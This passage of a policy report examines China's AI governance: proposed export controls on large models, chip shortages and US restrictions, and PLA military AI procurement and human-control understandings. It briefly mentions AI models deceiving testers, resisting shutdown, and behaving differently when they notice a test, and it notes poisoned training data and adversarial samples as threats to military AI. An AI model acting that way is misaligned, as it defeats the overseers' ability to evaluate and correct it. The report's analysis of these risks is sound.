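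Another reason for calm, an engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang, is that hardly anyone has enough computing power to use these models dangerously on a large scale. Hackers may not need to work on a large scale, though. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### The export rules of October 2026

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster named two signs that the talks were having an effect: a laboratory that stopped publishing its best model, and an open model with limits that the government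 had required.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that.
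- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above this line, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be overall performance, safety or even how much people use it.

The ministries would ban some exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Tools for finding software flaws would need a licence if they were capable enough.

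For large models, though, the proposal depends heavily on how the technology leaves the country. The table is based on the Commerce Ministry's published answers to reporters' questions.

| How a company takes a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
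| The company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| The company installs it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

A company could give a model to everyone in the world more easily than it could install it for one foreign bank. That would be strange if the ministries' main worry were misuse, but it makes more sense if they want to prevent Chinese companies from quietly selling valuable technology abroad while keeping the influence that open models bring. The bans on hacking tools, however, do treat misuse as the problem.

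The licensing rules are still only a proposal, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them on 3 December. One part took effect at once and requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any technology on the new list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a law firm founded in Beijing, stresses that registering does not give companies permission to export, and that they cannot yet rely on the promised automatic licences.

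### What has happened since

Registration did not stop open releases. According to ITHome, a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters and so falls well within the proposed controls. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear it can stop open releases but is not doing so.

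Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to criminals. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solved 81% of the problems on a difficult cybersecurity benchmark, while a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%, so the published model failed about twice as often. In Moonshot's own tests it remained about as good as the best American models at coding, so the company had weakened its cybersecurity skills without much damage to the rest.

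Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Luz Ding and Mark Anderson connect these decisions with the October proposal. The timing suggests that the proposal was not the only cause. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, a week after the ministries published their draft, and removing data from the training of such a large model in a week would have been difficult. Officials had been discussing limits with other companies since the summer, so Moonshot may have known that limits were coming. It may also simply have wanted to avoid blame for a disaster. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm.

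Alibaba probably kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed mainly for business reasons, although the decision looks like the more obvious sign of a crackdown. It launched the model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3 Max and the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of an argument inside the company in January, when engineers wanted to publish everything and managers wanted the income from selling access. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains more than a start-up does when customers have to use its servers. The proposed rules would also have given it an automatic licence to publish. Business may not have been the only reason, since Alibaba also strengthened the model's security.

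Neither of Webster's signs has clearly appeared. Alibaba had kept its best models closed before, and Moonshot may have chosen the limits in Kimi K3.1 Pro itself.

### Which controls have survived a cost

Political censorship has been the most durable of China's controls on AI. Officials kept it in 2023, when they were softening almost everything else, and have since turned it into a numerical test. But it has done little to reduce China's AI capability so far, so its survival doesn't show how much capability Beijing would give up to keep it.

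The controls that would have burdened developers most were never enforced. Regulators dropped the requirements that developers guarantee the accuracy of training data and retrain models by a deadline, and the government shelved the general AI law. Regulators may have been right to drop the first two, which were badly designed. The law is a better test of whether controls hold when they slow companies down, because legislators could have written a lighter one and so far have not.

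The limit on hacking skills is the only control here with a measured loss of capability. Companies accepted a worse model in one field, and officials at least encouraged them to. However, the weaker version is the one that foreigners and ordinary users can download. Moonshot evidently had a version without the restrictions, since it could not otherwise have reported the 90.5%. None of the rules on public chatbots would stop it from using that version internally, so China as a whole may have lost very little.

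Beijing has not yet imposed a binding rule to prevent loss of control over AI on the companies that train frontier models, so it has not had to decide whether to keep such a rule when it slows them down. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a model because it deceived its testers or resisted being shut down. The mandatory standard for agents could be the first test. Developers will probably argue that human approval makes their products too slow to compete, much as companies argued against the data rules in 2023. If the final standard still requires human approval, Beijing will have put human control ahead of its companies' speed for the first time.

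## Is China's lag at the frontier a choice or an effect of the chip shortage?

Regulation has placed little burden on Chinese AI companies, so it does not explain why their best models still trail American ones. Beijing may be content with models that are slightly behind. If it could train larger ones but prefers to use the chips elsewhere, that would support the view that it puts wide use of AI first. But Chinese companies may already be training the largest models their chips allow. In that case, modest spending on frontier AI is weak evidence of Beijing's aims, because even a government determined to reach AGI first could not spend much more.

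### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

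Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

All these figures compare Chinese models with American models that have already been released. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May after testing, and a Chinese company matches it in August. The published gap would be three months, although the Chinese company reached that level seven months after the American one. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but a company that is behind has less reason to hold back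 its best one. If AI is speeding up AI research, the gap between unreleased models matters more, because laboratories use those models to build the next generation.

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, gave investors a gloomier estimate in May 2026. According to Ifeng Technology's *Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-Character Financing Meeting* (2026), which summarises a leaked transcript, he said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power.

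### What the chips allow

*What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss Behind Closed Doors?* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that investors confirmed the transcript, in which Liang blames nearly the whole gap on computing power. He said the largest model in the world uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even with 50 billion yuan, because it would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s before doing any research. American companies might be reaching the limits of what larger models can do, he said, but Chinese companies had never had enough chips to find out.

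Forecasts of chip production support Liang, although he was raising money at the time and so had a reason to describe a problem that money could help solve. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations a second. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

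Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of this year's chips will use slower memory. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies smuggled in or stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, and the stockpile should run out this year. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia is making now.

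Huawei's chips are also better suited to running models than to training them. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei chips when answering users' questions, but eight to ten when training a frontier model. Training needs more raw calculation, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

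Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. The delivery company Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. However, the model is well below the frontier.

This difference weakens one argument for the wide-use view. A government with chips like these gets more out of them by running models for customers, even if it would rather train AGI. Some of Beijing's enthusiasm for practical applications may therefore be a sensible response to its hardware.

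The chip shortage is also large enough to account for the whole lag. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for training, which should put them about 13 months ahead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute found a lead of only about six and a half months, because Chinese companies recover roughly half the gap by training on the outputs of American models. On this estimate, Chinese laboratories are doing better than their chips would predict, so the lag can be explained without assuming that they lack ambition.

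### One Chinese data centre and one American one

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that it uses 170 megawatts, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

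Horinger is limited by chips, not electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much calculation with the same power. With those chips, Horinger could have the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s without using more electricity, but that would still be only 17% of Colossus 2. The rest of the gap is due to Horinger's smaller size. China has enough electricity for a much bigger site but lacks the chips to fill it.

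A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in China's proposed export rules, would be about four times as large as the run that Cunningham estimates Moonshot needed for Kimi K3.

1. On paper, Horinger's chips can do 1.6 × 10^20 simple calculations a second. They would probably have to train at a higher precision, which halves the rate to 8 × 10^19.
2. Large training runs on Huawei chips achieve about 30% of the theoretical rate, according to Cunningham. That leaves 2.4 × 10^19.
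3. Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days.
4. Colossus 2, with 14 times the capacity, would need about three and a half days on the same assumptions.

China already has a site, Horinger, that could train a much larger model than any Chinese company has trained, if its buildings can work as a single cluster and breakdowns don't waste too much time. But the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that a new model needs, because developers first have to test designs and data. In that case, the whole programme would occupy all of Horinger for at least eight months, and its current users would have to go elsewhere. Beijing could order this if it thought the result was worth the disruption, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has not done so.

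The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Huawei's Horinger site should grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at that rate, Horinger will then have about 3% of it.

The gap between American and Chinese companies is smaller in spending than in computing power. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five large American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That is seven or eight times as much, while Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. The two ratios differ partly because a dollar spent on a Huawei chip buys less than a third as much computing power, on paper, as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300.

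Chinese companies seem willing to spend more if they can find chips to buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story. That sum is about a third of the investment Goldman Sachs expected from the four Chinese companies for the whole year.

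### American controls and the ways around them

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to less powerful chips and to more countries through which Chinese buyers might obtain them, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The Trump administration partly relaxed the controls in 2025, when it gave Nvidia permission to sell the H200, a good but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers. It began to license sales case by case in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under export controls.

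Chinese buyers still get some restricted chips despite US export controls. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* examined 26 procurement and corporate records and found universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips, or renting time on them, from Chinese suppliers. One blacklisted university bought just two H200s, and the records don't show how many restricted chips Chinese buyers get overall.

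Renting chips abroad is easier to do on a large scale. Companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips China has bought, smuggled, made and rented total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

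On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to limit Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences.

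Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a licence, so the rule will not have its full effect until 2027. The department will consider applications case by case, so it could also soften the rule by granting many licences.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

American controls cause most of the shortage, but Beijing has added to it. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Chinese officials blocked imports. In July 2026 they told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number if they explained how many they wanted and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of the chips each company had an American licence to buy had to stay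 outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run the chips.

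An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, though it has better memory, so this stockpile can be compared with the other figures. In the table, each of the 200,000 Ascend 950s that Liang wanted counts as half an H100, the ratio Epoch AI gives for the better version of that chip.

| | H100-equivalents | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's computing power | 20,000 | Liang |
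| Horinger | 81,000 | Epoch AI |
| What Liang says he needs to train a model as large as the world's largest | 100,000 | Liang |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | CNA |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | Xataka |
| All the computing power available to China | 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |

The chips in Hong Kong would fill seven sites like Horinger, or six clusters of the size Liang asked for. His company, DeepSeek, says it cannot train larger models because it lacks computing power, yet the chips Beijing is leaving in warehouses would provide much more than it needs. DeepSeek's shortage is real, but it is partly the government's choice.

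#### What Beijing gets in return

Chinese officials have reasons to accept this disadvantage. Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly and could stop sales again, which would hurt companies that had built their systems around Nvidia. Officials also say they worry about the security of American chips.

Huawei also needs customers. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's, but these laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. When H200s stay in Hong Kong, Chinese engineers are a little more likely to have to make Huawei chips work.

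The state backed this policy in 2024 by creating the third round of its main chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Private buyers have followed. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's leading memory maker, whose shares rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026.

#### How soon Beijing expects AI to matter

Leaving 600,000 good chips unused makes much more sense if China's leaders expect the competition to last well into the 2030s, when a country with its own chip industry would be in a stronger position than one that had bought a few more chips in 2026. It would be reckless if they believed that whoever built AGI in the next two years would dominate the world, because Huawei will not make up the difference in time.

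The leaders may also have been too optimistic about how quickly Huawei would improve, and a company that depends on state support has little reason to correct them. Or they may think that 600,000 chips would not change much, since Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million H100s a year. That argument is reasonable for the whole country's computing power but much weaker for a single laboratory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that larger imports would matter a great deal. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

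The way officials relaxed the import limits in July suggests that they care about training better frontier models. They approved H200s for training but asked companies to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to ease the training bottleneck for a while without giving up on self-sufficiency.

The chips in Hong Kong fit neither the race view nor the wide-use view well, because they could train larger models or serve millions of users, and Chinese companies are short of computing power for both. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing is giving up some progress at the frontier and some use of AI today to depend less on the United States later.

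### What would settle the question

Early in 2027, the November rule will provide a test of whether China's lag is a choice. If American officials enforce it strictly, Chinese companies will lose much of the computing power they rent abroad, and keeping the H200s out will do them more harm. If Beijing then let most of those chips in for training, it would show that it is worried about falling behind. If it kept them out while Chinese laboratories slipped further back, it would be hard to argue that the leadership expects AGI to decide the competition soon.

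Officials could also give one company most of Huawei's best chips. Liang wants 200,000 Ascend 950s, nearly two-thirds of the 320,000 with fast memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. He complained that too many Chinese companies are building their own large models and that this scatters resources. Concentrating the chips would solve that problem but leave fewer chips for the others, and it would be the clearest sign of a race to AGI.

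The clearest test will come when Chinese chips are plentiful, which is unlikely before 2030 according to Epoch AI's projections. If Chinese laboratories then train models as large as the American ones, the shortage was probably what held them back. If they don't, Beijing will have chosen to stay behind. The test would be less clear if China could make enough chips to run models but not enough for the largest training runs. That may well be the case for several years, because Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's at running models than at training them.

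## How China's military weighs AI's advantages against loss of control

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to help its commanders see, decide and strike faster than American commanders. Most of that work can be done without the world's best model or a huge number of chips, but officers need systems they can trust in a war, and many Chinese military experts doubt that the PLA has them. The Party, which insists on commanding the army itself, also has to decide how much a machine may do without human approval.

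### What "intelligentised" warfare means

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings in modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatisation links them through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes Liu but points out that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and that it deliberately keeps the definition vague.

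Two other Chinese concepts show more clearly what the AI is for. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts that let its forces work together. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find and strike those weak points. Suppose a satellite photographs an American destroyer. Software could match the picture with radar and radio signals, predict the ship's course and recommend a missile to a commander. If that takes two minutes instead of an hour, the ship has little time to get away.

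Unmanned weapons would give China's military greater numbers. At Beijing's military parade in September 2025, the army showed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. A swarm of drones can overwhelm an enemy's defences, but people cannot steer each drone separately, so software has to do some of the coordinating.

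The PLA also wants to influence what its opponents think. It calls people's emotions, beliefs and reasoning the "cognitive domain" and treats it as a place to fight, like the sea or the air. If people in Taiwan believed that resistance was hopeless and that no ally would come, China might achieve its aims without invading.

### Taiwan and American strengths

The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) finds that the PLA measures itself against the United States, its "strong enemy". The PLA is supposed to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and counterbalance American nuclear forces by 2027. But American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les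 États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026).

In a war over Taiwan, China would face American submarines, which are harder to detect than its own, and American satellites. AI might help with both. PLA units have asked for software that recognises submarines by their sound in sonar data and helps torpedoes home in on them, and for algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's efforts to narrow the American advantage under the sea.

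China has already combined military exercises with propaganda. The Pentagon found that during China's drills around Taiwan in May and October 2024, accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens exaggerated the PLA's abilities and claimed that the United States and Japan were unwilling to help. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that Chinese military researchers had complained that too few staff knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing posts. Language models could largely solve this problem.

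### What the military is trying to buy

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants is its own requests for proposals. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*. They translated the documents with a language model, read a large share of them, and checked the translations against the Chinese. The table gives examples.

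| Purpose | What PLA units asked for |
|---|---|
| Advising commanders | Forecasts of unrest and political tension, based on news, social media and business data |
| Controlling drones | A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles |
| Finding targets | Software to spot camouflaged soldiers, and to help missiles tell a target from its background |
| Assessing strikes | Estimates of damage to buildings from drone pictures |
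| Deceiving people | A library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes |
| Resisting deception | Four different models for detecting deepfakes |
| Internal security | Portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet |

The range of more than 200 miles is greater than the width of the Taiwan Strait. But most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they look like experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues also admit some documents are ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, and some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics without AI.

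Advertisements don't show whether a unit got what it wanted. An earlier study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. The PLA seems to be trying out many suppliers, including civilian ones, partly because China's state defence companies have struggled to develop this technology.

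Even a contract doesn't show that a product worked or that soldiers use it. Both studies also leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most advanced weapons. China spent about $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, by one disputed American estimate, and a collection of small experiments is a poor guide to where most of that money went.

### Military uses of DeepSeek and Qwen

The PLA gets its language models from the same companies that supply the public. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That August, another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents,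 analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to work with systems for propaganda and "psychological attack".

These uses don't require the most capable models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on infrared and electromagnetic signals. Judging by their names, these models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many as the larger one, and 16 chips would be a very small share of those in Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

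McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. The documents they reviewed contain no sign of a separate military race to AGI, which fits the view that Beijing puts wide use of AI first, at least for the military. However, a secret programme would not appear in public advertisements.

They argue that export controls that slow China's laboratories will eventually slow its military too. That is reasonable for future models, but the PLA can keep using open-weight models it has already downloaded. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. Some units evidently disagree, because McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests from between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware. They also found many documents that required Chinese technology,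 and they could not estimate how many American chips the PLA uses.

### What Chinese military experts worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration.

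Many of their worries concern data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. The services also have trouble sharing the data they have. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its engineers have to train AI mostly on exercises and simulations, which are less intense than combat. A system could therefore do well in drills and fail in its first battle. Data from a real war would not entirely solve the problem, because the enemy tries to deceive, and it can be hard to establish afterwards what a sensor detected.

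An enemy could also attack the AI itself. Several authors warned that someone might corrupt its training data or show it an "adversarial sample", an image altered slightly so that the AI misidentifies it. Others feared that hackers could take control of a system without its owners noticing.

The experts were also afraid of losing control of AI and of starting or widening a war by accident. They worried about false alarms, about people trusting a machine's advice too readily, and about AI in nuclear command or early-warning systems, where nobody could explain its conclusions. A false warning of incoming missiles is more dangerous if AI has made both sides faster, because officers may feel they have to respond before they can check it. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that many of these experts thought the result could be rapid, uncontrollable and possibly nuclear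 escalation.

Despite these concerns, they generally favoured developing AI, which they called a "double-edged sword", because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent. They mostly recommended technical remedies, such as methods that learn from small amounts of data, partnerships with commercial firms and large numbers of cheap sensors.

It is hard to know how widely the PLA's commanders share these doubts. Chinese authors take a professional risk when they criticise the military, so Bresnick counts a recommendation to improve something as evidence that the author thinks it is weak. This method is sensible, but it could exaggerate the doubts, since engineers everywhere recommend more research on their own subjects. Many authors also had no access to secret systems.

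Some of the PLA experts' complaints are out of date. They wrote that AI could not understand abstract concepts or reason on its own, and language models have since become much better at both. But better models do not supply missing combat data, and models that behave differently when they notice a test give the PLA a new reason to distrust its own evaluations. Procurement records from 2023 and 2024 show that the military was working on some of the old problems, especially combining data from different sensors, and that its experts' doubts had not stopped it from experimenting with AI for nearly every military task.

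Probasco and colleagues describe a newer way a crisis could go wrong. The PLA wants AI that forecasts world events from news and social media. Governments often send warnings through public statements and visible ship movements, and expect experienced officials on the other side to interpret them. If an AI system mistook an American warning for preparation to attack, Beijing might respond to a threat Washington never intended to make.

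### Does AI centralise command or delegate it?

Mao wrote that the Party commands the gun. Xi repeated the demand on state television in March 2026, saying that the army holds the gun and must be loyal to the Party, according to ČT24's *Místo dřívějších desítek jednalo generálů šest. V čínské armádě pokračují čistky*. Beijing had removed or investigated 37 generals within a year. More than 40 generals attended the legislature's session in 2025, but only six attended in 2026. These purges have concentrated military authority more than at any time since Mao, according to the American commission's 2026 report, as described in Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*.

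A leader who distrusts his generals has good reason to want AI that shows him the battlefield directly. The PLA also doubts the judgement of many of its officers and sees decision-support software as a way to compensate. Headquarters could use the software to follow each unit's actions and send it detailed orders, which would give mediocre officers fewer chances to make bad decisions.

Bresnick warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may prevent the PLA from making good use of these systems. If software can identify a target for a ship's captain within seconds, but the captain has to wait an hour for permission to fire, the software's speed is of little use. Letting the captain act on its advice immediately would remove the delay, but it would give junior officers the independence that the Party distrusts.

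The purges probably make this worse. New commanders have less experience, so they are less able to recognise bad advice from a machine. They may also be afraid to overrule it, because they could blame the software for a failure only if they had followed it.

Autonomous weapons are harder to reconcile with Party command. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would try to jam each other's communications, and the experts in Bresnick's study doubted that the PLA could keep fast, high-capacity links working. If drones turn back when they lose contact, the enemy can defeat a whole swarm with a jammer. If they carry on, software selects the targets and no commander can call off the attack.

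AI therefore centralises command while the network works and delegates it when the network fails. The PLA has not said publicly whether it would let a drone that is out of contact act on its own. The request for a system to control 80 aircraft is ambiguous, since "control" could mean approving every strike or just assigning an area to search. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, so a person could still decide whether to fire. However, they largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so their sample probably understates the PLA's interest in weapons that act alone.

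The Party will probably welcome AI for advice and for monitoring its own officers, but be much more nervous about AI that can open fire. It may abandon that preference in a war where American drones keep fighting after they lose contact and Chinese drones don't.

### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

China and the United States have reached two understandings on military AI. President Biden and Xi reached the first in Lima in November 2024, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement. President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of their understanding on television the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is a Xinhua report carried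 in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China's official summary echoed this point |
| November 2026, military action | Bessent said both leaders wanted people to take part in "any military decisions" by SI, and did not want it to act on its own in "major military actions" | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

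"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so Bessent did not mean only systems far beyond human ability.

The Chinese and American records match in 2024 but not in 2026. The 2026 Chinese report mentions no agreement on military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not as a settled point between the two men. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is compatible with his own words. But the report does not commit Beijing to it, and the two governments could have issued a joint text. In the same week, they and Russia published nearly identical versions of a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". None of the declaration's four points, as listed in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), mentions AI.

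Even the 2024 understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not forbid using AI to detect a supposed attack, judge its severity or recommend a response, uses that worried some of the Chinese experts. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on would formally make the decision but have little real control over it. The Pentagon expects China to keep much of its nuclear force at higher readiness by 2030, which could leave Chinese leaders less time to question a warning.

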